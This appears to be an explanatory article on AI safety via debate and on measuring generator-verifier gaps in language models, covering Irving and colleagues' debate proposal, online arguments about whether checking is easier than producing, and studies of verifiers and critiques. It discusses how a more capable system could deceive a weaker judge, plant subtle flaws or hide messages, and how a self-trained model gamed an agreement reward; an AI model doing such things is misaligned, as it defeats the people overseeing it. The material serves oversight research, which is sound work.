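# Generator-verifier gaps in language models as evidence for AI safety via debate

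## What does AI debate assume about checking and producing answers?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions honestly when people cannot check the answers on their own. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually weaker than the debaters, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method, which assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

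A more familiar, related idea is that people and machines judge answers better than they produce them. Most people can tell whether a soup is good even if they can't cook a good one. In research on language models, the generator is the model or person that produces an answer, and the verifier is the model or person that judges it. The generator-verifier gap is how much answers improve when a verifier selects among them, compared with taking the generator's answers as they come. Researchers often cite such gaps in support of debate. Whether the gaps do support it depends partly on their size and partly on what debate assumes, which differs from the slogan "verification is easier than generation".

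### Supervising answers that people cannot check

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding some outputs over others, so someone has to be able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard this is for a human supervisor. On the easiest tasks, the supervisor can demonstrate what to do, such as labelling an image or steering a robot's gripper to pick up a block. On other tasks, the supervisor can't demonstrate what to do but can still judge the result. For example, a person who has no idea how to move a robot's joints to make it do a backflip can watch an attempt and say whether it succeeded.

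On harder tasks, the supervisor can't reliably judge answers either. The behaviour may be too complicated to follow, or the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. Training with such a supervisor rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are. One remedy is to train a system to produce critiques as well as answers. A critique states a specific flaw that someone else can check, and a person may recognise a flaw when shown it even if they would never have found it themselves. But a critique can also be wrong or misleading in a way the supervisor misses, and then someone has to criticise the critique.

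The paper's sequence runs from doing a task, to judging an answer, to judging a critique of the answer, to judging a critique of that critique, and so on. Continuing the sequence without stopping leads to debate. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go as played by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human. Nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether one of its moves is good. But a second copy of the program can answer with a countermove, the first copy can respond, and when the game ends even a novice can count the score.

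### The debate game

In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so neither system gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. The systems learn by playing against each other many times. Because the debates are for training, a user can later take a system's opening answer without running a debate.

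The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the two systems, answers Alaska, and Bob, the other, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which favors Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which favors Bali again. The judge may have felt sure at each point and been wrong, because there was always a relevant fact the judge had not thought of. The debate therefore ends when one system resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

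This exchange leaves out many considerations, such as Bali's beaches and the pleasant Alaskan summer. The two systems follow a single line through the tree of all possible arguments, and a system that abandons its line loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to beat Alice's first answer. Irving and colleagues argue that one line can stand in for the whole tree if both players are strong. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns something about which of them is better, even without being able to evaluate the moves.

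Debate favours the truth only if the paper's central claim holds: when two systems debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose Bob invented the two-week passport service. Alice then has to know or suspect that he made it up, say so, and get the judge to believe her over Bob. If Bob can answer every correction with another invention that sounds just as plausible, the claim is false for that question and that judge. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question, and several of their other hopes depend on it. One is that when neither system can improve its chances by changing strategy, both will be telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Another is that ordinary training methods can bring the systems close to that state.

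In their own small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify the digit from those pixels alone. Competition between the agents raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. This is a large effect, but the setting favored honesty because the agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. "AI safety via debate" notes that debate works only if the evidence the agents reveal cannot be a lie. Bob's claim about the passport service is different because the judge has only his word for it.

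The paper also makes a mathematical argument. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program, H, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If H answers a question q directly, it can handle the class of problems called P, which a computer can solve quickly. If a powerful model supplies a solution x and H only checks it, H can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In symbols, the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x), meaning that H accepts some x. With an opponent in the game, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has a statement x that convinces H whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem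 in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

One of the paper's examples shows how debate extends what a judge can check. The question is how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number x. The judge can add, subtract and test a single number for primality, but could never do the count. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and Bob again picks a part with a false count. The range halves each time until the debaters disagree about one number, which the judge tests.

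Bob has to know a true count to tell which half is false, so refuting Alice may take him about as much work as answering the question himself. Alice still loses, because the argument ends at a step the judge can check. The example also assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and never make mistakes. Irving and colleagues stress that their results about complexity classes are analogies, and they do not expect real training to reach anything like the whole of PSPACE.

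### Four claims that often go under one name

The phrase "verification is easier than generation" can mean at least four different things.

- A model judges better than it produces. Asked to plan a trip, it often gets the plan wrong; shown someone's plan, it can usually say whether the plan will work.
- A model can state the flaws it detects. It does more than give the Bali plan a low mark. It can say that the passport will arrive too late.
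- A weak verifier can check a strong generator. A person or a small model can reliably tell whether a much more capable system has planned the trip well.
- A refuter beats a liar. When one system argues for a false answer and another argues against it, the judge ends up siding with the one telling the truth.

These are easy to confuse. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a person looking for bugs in computer code. Leike observes that people are poor at finding all the bugs, but if a language model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it far more easily than they could have found it. Leike draws the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. The example is convincing, but it describes a person judging a critique that a model produced. It does not show that the person could have judged the code unaided,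 or that the model finds bugs more reliably than it avoids writing them. The example also includes no one with an interest in hiding the bug.

That last difference matters a good deal for debate because a verifier might catch nine in ten of the mistakes a generator makes by accident and still miss most of the errors in answers the generator chose because verifiers tend to accept them. Training pushes systems to find such answers whenever the reward depends on the judge's approval. In a debate, the liar can also reply, so the refuter must find the flaw and then defend that finding against an opponent trying to make it look mistaken.

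Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also propose training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and decide most debates in the human's place. They reason that this model need not be as capable as the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. This assumption concerns a judge and debaters of unequal ability. A model that judges its own answers well could still be unable to judge those of a much stronger model.

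Most published measurements test whether a model judges answers better than it produces them. Debate needs a refuter who can beat a liar, and neither property guarantees the other. In the prime-counting game, the refuter wins even though checking is no easier than producing, since Bob works as hard as Alice. Conversely, a model with a large gap could lose debates because its correct critiques fail to persuade the judge. A measured gap is therefore evidence about debate only under further assumptions about the liar and the judge.

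### Is checking easier in principle?

Some writers have tried to settle this question without measurements, usually by citing the complexity classes P and NP. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. People who share this belief often assume that checking is also easier than doing in work generally.

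Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the examples of sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve and almost none to check, and the Instagram website, which took engineers years to write although anyone can quickly see whether it works. But Wei also points out that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

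The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the appeal to P and NP proves very little, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the theory supports only "a less impressive claim", that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. The post then gives a problem outside NP for which checking is harder than generating. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes instead of running for ever. But a checker must decide whether a given program halts, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

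Several commenters objected that this example compares two different kinds of task. Writing a halting program takes only one program, while the impossible task is to build a procedure that correctly decides whether any given program halts. One commenter pointed out that the fair comparison would be with generating all the programs that halt, which nobody can do either. Checking a single program is often trivial, because a program with no loops and no calls to itself will halt, and the easiest programs to write are mostly of that kind.

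The commenter who asked for a fair counterpart also proposed an example that seems to suit Wentworth's purpose better. A semiprime is the product of two prime numbers. Producing a large one takes a single multiplication, while confirming that a given large number is a semiprime may require finding its factors, which is very hard. But whoever produced the number knows its factors and can supply them, which reduces the check to one multiplication too. This fits a complaint elsewhere in the thread that "verifying" in complexity theory means checking a proof that comes with the answer. The generator in the halting example supplies no proof. A verifier who can reject any answer that lacks a proof it can follow is in a much stronger position than one who must judge every answer it receives.

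Another commenter went further and argued that, for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking can never be harder than solving, since the verifier can ignore the proof and solve the problem by the generator's method. The argument is sound for a verifier with the generator's abilities, but it is little help to a debate judge, because debate is meant for cases where the debaters have abilities the judge lacks.

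The longest exchange under the post began with a commenter's argument that, although hard borderline cases exist, people who delegate work rarely have to judge them. The commenter's example was the task of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can do this by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and perhaps a philosophical account of what "tall" means, but the person who ordered the pile can just ask for a taller one. In the same way, someone who wants a program that halts can send back one they can't understand.

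A defender of the post answered that this works only when the worker is not trying to deceive. An adversary will search for work that seems clearly acceptable but isn't, so the person checking it will see no reason to send it back. The defender also argued that everyday examples of delegation are a biased sample, because people mostly delegate tasks whose results are easy to check. Almost nobody would feel competent to review a scientific paper if missing an error carried a death sentence, and in the defender's view, reviewing seems easier than writing because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

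The first commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation does not require catching everything. A "meaningful probability of being caught" is enough. The commenter then turned to software security, where the post's side looked strongest. Finding a vulnerability is hard because the defender has to watch the whole program, while an attacker needs only one weak spot. But once someone names the weak spot, confirming it is usually easy, and AI systems could do the searching. The commenter asked for a counterexample, a piece of software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has correctly pointed it out.

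Wentworth's post attacked the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it. The later challenge about software concerns whether a person can recognise a true critique, which is much closer to what debate requires and which the halting example does not address.

The post's defender was not persuaded, arguing that people would seldom notice such counterexamples even if they were common. The defender added that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that a lawyer can expose a flaw in the other side's case and still fail to make the jury understand it. This is weak evidence because, as another reader noted, juries may go wrong because the court explains their task badly or because they ignore it, and nobody in the thread had separated these causes from a failure to follow the argument. The first commenter had looked at some results from an underhanded C contest, where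 entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C programs, and found that lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. That is better evidence, but it comes from one person's look at a contest among humans, and the open question concerns deceptions by systems more capable than the judge.

Even if true critiques are always easy to confirm, confirming that a flaw exists is different from confirming that there are none, which several readers thought was what people need from AI. One described a loop in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system reports the next, without anyone ever gaining good reason to believe that the work is sound. Another gave the example of a plan that might contain a dangerous hidden message. Even if the plan is harmless, people can't prove that by inspecting it, however long they look. Debate can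 provide some evidence that there are no flaws, which corresponds to the "for every y" in the formula above. An opponent who wins by exposing the hidden message has a strong reason to look for it, so if a capable opponent finds nothing, that is evidence that there is nothing to find. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, takes checking to be generally "easy". At least one commenter rejected that description as inaccurate. Wentworth thinks checking is generally hard, and argues that anyone who researches a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator in depth will usually find faults that make its owner's life worse and that the owner never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers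 do not see. Wentworth likewise expects that if people hand safety research over to AI systems, the results will be bad in important ways that nobody notices.

One reader replied that Wentworth had changed the claim, because Christiano's slogan was that checking is *easier* than producing. A refrigerator with hidden faults counts against that only if building a better one would be easier than noticing the faults. Another reader said that finding out whether a chair is comfortable takes much less effort than making one. Wentworth answered with the example of a sore neck caused by a badly placed desk and screen, which took some thought to trace. Wentworth argued that the properties that are easy to check tend not to include all the ones that matter, and that where safety is at stake, one essential property that is hard to check is enough to block delegation.

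Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different quantities. A task can be much easier to check than to do and still be too hard for the person checking it. The relative difficulty matters to someone choosing between building a chair and buying one. A debate judge has to reach the right verdict, so checking must be easy enough for the judge, given whatever help the debaters provide. Even when the gap between checking and producing is large, a verifier can be wrong most of the time about the hardest answers.

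Complexity theory also does not apply to many of the questions people most want to ask. A comment under the later post gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best by the buyer's own long-term values. No one can write that condition down as a formula. Even a mathematical proof that a certain model is best would not help, because the buyer could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct. Someone objected that this is not a "problem" in the theory's sense. That is true, so the theory gives no reason to expect that checking a choice is easier than making it, or that it is not. The same applies to research whose value becomes clear only with time. Another reader listed zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among ideas that seemed good until people had built or sold them, in some cases for decades.

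Argument alone therefore gives examples on both sides but no way to tell which are typical of the work people want from AI. The commenter who defended checking suggested choosing tasks where the truth eventually becomes known, such as software that someone can attack, and recording how much time and expertise people need to recognise a flaw. The corresponding step for language models is to have them both produce and judge answers to the same questions, then compare the results.

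## How is the gap between judging and producing measured?

Comparing how well a model produces answers with how well it judges them takes care, because guessing earns very different scores on the two tasks. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, contrast the questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" A model that knows nothing about France has almost no chance of producing "Paris", but if half the capitals it is asked to judge are right, it will judge about half of them correctly by guessing. So if a model scores 40% on open questions and 60% on such yes-or-no questions, we can't conclude that it judges better than it produces, because guessing alone would score about 50% on the yes-or-no questions.

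One remedy is to subtract a baseline from the verifier's accuracy. Davidson and colleagues use the accuracy of always giving the more likely verdict, which is max(α, 1 − α) if a share α of the proposed answers is wrong. When one proposal in ten is wrong, a verifier scores above zero only if its accuracy exceeds 90%. The corrected score shows whether the verdicts carry any information, but it is still on a different scale from the share of questions the model answers correctly.

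### Letting the verifier choose

The more common solution is to measure the quality of answers before and after the verifier chooses among them. In best-of-N selection, the generator produces N answers to each question, the verifier rates them, and the researcher keeps the highest-rated one. The researcher then compares the share of kept answers that are correct with the share of all answers that are correct. Both figures describe answers to the same questions, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other.

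Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used best-of-N to measure answering, judging and critiquing on the same scale. They prefer it to verdict accuracy for two reasons. First, accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad answers the verifier sees, which varies between generators. Second, a verifier can raise its accuracy by noticing which questions are hard, without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Best-of-N removes that advantage because it compares only answers to the same question.

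Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a general definition of the generator-verifier gap. Write J(f) for the average score of the answers from generator f, and J(f | g) for the average score after verifier g has discarded some answers or given them less weight. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f | g) − J(f).

A gap of zero means the verifier's choices were no better than random, and a negative gap means it tended to choose worse answers. In self-verification, f and g are the same model.

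A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room that the generator left. On a test where each answer is right or wrong,

relative gap = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before),

worked out for each question and then averaged over all questions.

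Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, start from a different procedure, in which the generator keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. Their measure is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

On a single question, with a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the verifier gain equals the generator-verifier gap.

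### A worked example

Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's true positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 70%, while one that guesses scores 50%.

Suppose this verifier checks 100 answers from a generator that is right 60% of the time on every question. It accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 54 are correct, or 73%, which is a gain of 13 points over the generator alone. The largest possible gain is 40 points, so the relative gap is 0.13 / 0.40, or about 0.32.

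If the same verifier checks a generator that is right 95% of the time, it accepts 85.5 of every 95 correct answers and 2.5 of every 5 wrong ones, so 97.2% of accepted answers are correct. The gain is only 2.2 percentage points, but the relative gap rises to 0.43.

This assumes that the stronger generator's mistakes are as easy to catch as the weaker one's. If they are subtler and the verifier accepts 80% of them, the gain falls to 0.5 points and the relative gap falls to 0.11.

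| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator, equally visible errors | Stronger generator, subtler errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers: share correct | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers: share accepted | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Accepted answers: share correct | 73.0% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Verifier gain | 13.0 points | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Relative gap | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% | 55% |
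| Plain accuracy of the verdicts | 74% | 88% | 86.5% |

In the first two columns, the gain shrinks by more than four fifths as the generator improves, while the relative gap grows by a third and balanced accuracy stays the same. A researcher could therefore report that the gap shrank or that it grew, depending on the measure. The gap and the relative gap also moved in opposite directions when Song and colleagues compared real Qwen-2 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Under one way of checking, the gap was 2.78 points for the smaller model and 1.97 for the larger, while the relative gap rose from about 0.10 to 0.14.

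The two headlines are compatible because when this kind of verifier accepts an answer, it multiplies the odds that the answer is correct. The multiplier is the share of correct answers it accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts, or 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. It turns odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%) into 2.7 to 1 (73%), and odds of 19 to 1 (95%) into about 34 to 1 (97.2%). The verifier is equally informative in both cases, but the same multiplier adds fewer percentage points when the starting accuracy is already high. With subtler errors, the multiplier itself drops to about 1.1, so the verifier is less informative.

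Which of the last two columns is more realistic depends on the kind of errors the generator makes, and there is evidence for the subtler kind. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared generators on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, one verifier rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's.

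This is compatible with the finding in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) that programs by weaker models were more likely to be wrong even after passing a set of automatic tests. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In the table, the verifier is much worse at catching the stronger generator's subtler errors, yet only 4.5% of that generator's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 27% of the weaker generator's. Deciding whether to use an accepted answer requires the first figure, and assessing whether a verifier can keep up with a stronger generator requires the second.

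### What each figure leaves out

Plain accuracy is the least informative figure in the table. The verifier's verdicts are 74% accurate with the weaker generator and 88% accurate with the stronger one, but a verifier that accepted every answer from the stronger generator would be 95% accurate and improve nothing. Under Davidson and colleagues' correction, the example verifier scores 14 points above the lazy strategy with the weaker generator and 7 points below it with the stronger one, although it improves the answers in both cases.

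Verifier gain doesn't measure how many correct answers the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepted 0.9% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones would have the same multiplier of 1.8, and therefore the same 13-point gain with the weaker generator. But the generator would need about 135 attempts to get one answer accepted, instead of one or two. Balanced accuracy would reveal the problem, because this verifier would score 50.2%, barely above chance.

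Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally important even when a judge most needs to avoid accepting wrong answers. A verifier that accepted only 50% of correct answers but rejected 90% of wrong ones would also score 70%. Of the answers this verifier accepted from the weaker generator, 88% would be correct, a gain of 28 points instead of 13.

The worked example also assumes that the generator has the same chance of success on every question. Suppose instead that it always answers the same 60% of the questions correctly and always gets the other 40% wrong. The verifier's accepted answers, pooled across the test, are still 73% correct, because it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But resampling never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the real improvement is zero. Lu and colleagues checked their measure against resampling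 for 144 pairs of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per question. The measure predicted the real gains well, and better with ten attempts than with three. It is therefore a sound way to rank pairs of models, although its estimate of the gain on a particular test may be off.

The relative gap is unstable when the generator is good, because it depends on very few wrong answers. In a test with 200 answers, a generator that is right 95% of the time makes ten mistakes. If the verifier accepts five of them, the relative gap is 0.43. If it accepts six, the relative gap is 0.32, the same as for the weaker generator, so one different verdict removes the apparent growth in the gap.

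Averaging question by question can also make the relative gap negative when the gap itself is positive. If filtering raises accuracy from 20% to 40% on one question and lowers it from 98% to 96% on another, accuracy improves by nine points on average. But the relative changes, which divide each change by the room left for improvement, are +0.25 and −1, and their average is −0.38. In Song and colleagues' results, a few models have a positive gap and a negative relative gap on the same test.

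Best-of-N accuracy depends on N. If the example verifier picks at random whenever it cannot separate the answers, the weaker generator's accuracy rises from 60% to 69.6% with two draws and 72.1% with three, but never exceeds 73%. Stroebl and colleagues make the general point that more attempts can't reduce the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, so an imperfect verifier limits accuracy however many attempts are allowed. They distinguish such verifiers, which accept or reject each answer separately, from rankers, which only pick the best of a batch.

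These figures also leave out the harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as worth 1, no program as 0, and a faulty program that passed the tests as a loss of up to 8. When the penalty for faulty programs was high, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero. In the worked example, despite the 13-point gain, accepting the weaker generator's answers is a net loss if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 2.7 times the benefit of a correct one.

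Some researchers use the same name for a nearly opposite quantity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. A large gap by this definition indicates a poor verifier. A perfect verifier makes this gap zero, while it makes Song and colleagues' gap as large as possible. With ten draws from the weaker generator, at least one answer is almost always correct, and the example verifier picks a correct one 73% of the time, so this gap would be 27 points.

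### Choices that change the result

Even with the formula fixed, the sign of the gap can depend on how the model is asked for a verdict and which answers are kept. Song and colleagues used two main formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without explanation, and the answer's score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the combined probability of both words. In the written-out format, the model briefly explains its judgement before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten. On grade-school maths problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model had a gap of +1.8 points when it wrote out its reasons and gave a yes-or-no verdict. With multiple choice, the gap was −5.6 when the top-scoring fifth of its answers to each question were kept, +2.4 when every answer scoring at least 0.7 was kept, and −1.1 when that threshold was raised to 0.8. Song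 and colleagues mostly report the thresholds that worked best, which is reasonable for finding out what a model can do but slightly overstates the verifier's ability.

It also matters which model produced the wrong answers. Lu and colleagues test each verifier on its own answers, on answers from related models and on answers from unrelated models, and report the three separately because the gains differ. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) isolates one reason by presenting models with the same errors either as part of their own output or as someone else's work. Models often missed errors in their own output that they caught in someone else's, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Making the models continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that they could have detected most of the errors they missed and that a poor self-verification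 score may reflect habit more than inability.

Researchers who write the wrong answers themselves must decide how plausible to make them. Davidson and colleagues observe that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". A verifier tested only on answers like "Banana" will have a high true negative rate, but this is little evidence that it can catch plausible errors. Using answers from a real generator avoids this choice, but the mix of right and wrong answers then varies with the generator's ability. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the verifier eight answers to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. This makes balanced accuracy comparable across generators, but the verifier sees far more errors than it would in ordinary use.

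Compute can produce a gap by itself. Checking an answer at length, many times over, costs much more than writing it, and a fair comparison would let the generator spend the same amount. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

C = S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In their main experiment, checks were up to twice as long as solutions and each solution received 32 of them, so one checked solution cost as much as 65 unchecked ones. The alternative use of that budget is majority voting, which draws many solutions and takes the most common final answer. When Singhi and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, verification looked efficient, matching majority voting with a quarter as many. At equal compute, it needed eight times as much to match majority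 voting, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. A gap measured without counting the cost may show only that more thinking leads to better answers, which is a different claim from checking being easier than producing.

Majority voting also makes it less clear what counts as a verifier. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, treat agreement among a model's own answers as a form of verification and call the improvement a positive generation-verification gap, although no model judges the answers. If the 60% generator answers five times and its errors are independent, the majority is right at least 68% of the time, a gain of eight points without a verifier. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model to agree with its own majority answer for long enough, it learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which produced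 perfect agreement regardless of whether the answer was correct.

Most studies also tell the verifier what to check for. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that the literature compares producing a solution with checking one "against a given standard", and that writing the standard is also a production task. A sudoku grid comes with its rules, but someone choosing a refrigerator has to work out the criteria first. A study that supplies the criteria doesn't measure that step.

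Critiques are difficult to score because someone has to decide whether each one is right. Saunders and colleagues measured critiquing by having the model criticise an answer and counting the answer as poor if the critique was valid and serious. Human labellers judged the critiques on a summarisation task, and a program with access to the correct answers judged them on artificial tasks such as adding two six-digit numbers. As they acknowledge, this lets the model "try out" critiques in which it has little confidence. The model can search for flaws without being penalised for false criticisms, because the check filters them out. A verifier that answers only yes or no doesn't get this help.

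With the weaker generator, this advantage can raise the share of correct answers from 60% to 68% even if the critic cannot tell which answers are flawed. Suppose the critic alleges a flaw in every answer and happens to name a real one in 30% of the wrong answers. The check clears all 60 correct answers and exposes 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 60 of the remaining 88 are correct. The same model would gain nothing as a yes-or-no verifier, so the critique gap, which is meant to measure how much a model detects but fails to explain, would be negative.

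Saunders and colleagues expect this effect to be small for larger models, since confirming a critique is easy compared with finding one, and they regard any that remains as a real benefit of involving a person. That is fair if the person's judgments of critiques are nearly always correct. If the person can be fooled, the same search also turns up false critiques that sound convincing. As a partial test, Saunders and colleagues replaced the human check with the model's own rating of how helpful each critique was. The two versions performed about equally on the summarisation task, though the results were noisy.

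## Can models explain the flaws they detect?

To check a claim that an answer is bad, a supervisor or debate judge needs to know what is wrong and where to look. If Alice recognises that Bob's holiday plan will fail but can't say why, the judge has only her word against his. Skill at judging answers therefore helps a debater only if they can also explain the flaws they find.

The most direct test of whether models can explain the flaws they detect is still a 2022 OpenAI study by Saunders and colleagues. They compared how well the same models answered, judged and criticised, and introduced the idea of a critique gap between a model's ability to detect a flaw and its ability to state it. Their models were far weaker than today's, so the results are partly of historical interest, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026.

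In a discussion they label speculative, Saunders and colleagues suggest that having a model explain flaws could catch problems that training a system directly on the model's verdicts would miss. Their example is a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. People would label code containing it as fine, and a model trained on those labels would learn to accept it. But a model trained to write critiques that people can confirm might point the vulnerability out. If a model can write good answers but can't explain why a worse answer is worse, its critiques do nothing to discourage the worse answer, and training on them will favour answers that merely look good.

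### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues took five pretrained language models of differing ability and trained each one to answer questions, judge whether an answer had a flaw, write critiques, judge whether a critique was valid and helpful, and revise answers. Training the same model on every task matters because a separate critic might have information that the generator lacks. Joint training should give the critic access to whatever information the generator has about its own mistakes. The models learned only by imitating examples, so they were unlikely to produce critiques that no human labeller would have written.

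The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and other web pages. One story is about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. In the sample answer, the setting is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is actually a video game, because the king is called "Minecraft Steve" in the passage.

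Summaries have no answer key, so the study added four artificial tasks on which a program could check both answers and critiques exactly.

For the comparison itself, a model wrote two answers to each question. The study then measured three quantities:

- G is the average quality of the answers as they come.
- D is the average quality of the answers the model's own verdicts select. The model gives each answer a probability of containing a flaw, and the one with the lower probability wins.
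- C is the average quality of the answers that the model's critiques select. A person or a checking program judges the critiques of both answers, and the less seriously flawed answer wins.

D − G is the generator-verifier gap for best-of-2, and D − C is the critique gap.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and its two answers are independent. Out of 100 pairs, 36 contain two right answers, 16 contain two wrong ones, and 48 contain one of each. The choice between answers affects accuracy only in the 48 mixed pairs. Picking at random gets 24 of them right, for 60% overall. If following the model's verdicts gives the right answer in 36 of the 48, D is 72%.

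Suppose the model can name a real flaw in the wrong answer in 12 of the mixed pairs. The person rejects those 12 answers and tosses a coin for the other 36 pairs, which gives 12 + 18 = 30 right choices. C is then 66%, and the critique gap is 6 points. To close the gap, the model would have to name the flaw in 24 of the 48 pairs. In general, if the model's verdicts are right in a share p of mixed pairs, it has to name the flaw in a share 2p − 1 for its critiques to do as well, provided that the person never accepts a false critique.

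For summaries, labellers had to judge quality. They rated answers from 1 to 7, looked for answers with no flaws, and compared selected answers with answers taken without selection. In that last comparison, always selecting the better of two answers gives a win rate of only 75%, because half the time the selected answer is compared with itself, which counts as half a win.

### What the 2022 study found

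Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped people find flaws. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the strongest model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also criticised more of the model's own summaries (78%, compared with 54% for labellers working alone) and rated them lower (an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

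To test whether labellers were simply accepting bad critiques, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries and record the subtle flaw they had planted in each. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the help led labellers to more real flaws without adding many more spurious ones. This part of the experiment comes closest to debate, since someone was trying to deceive the judge. But even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the deceiver could not reply.

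Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labellers found no flaw in over 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest model's. But larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, and this ability grew faster than the difficulty of finding flaws. The trend was less clear on the artificial tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. Human critiques were still considerably more helpful than the best model's.

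In the best-of-2 comparison, judging answers beat producing them on every task, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Choosing answers by their critiques also beat using answers without selection. But the critique gap was positive on some tasks and negative on others.

| Task | What a critique must state | Critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one aspect of a passage | Any flaw that a person accepts as valid | Positive |
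| 3-SAT: set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
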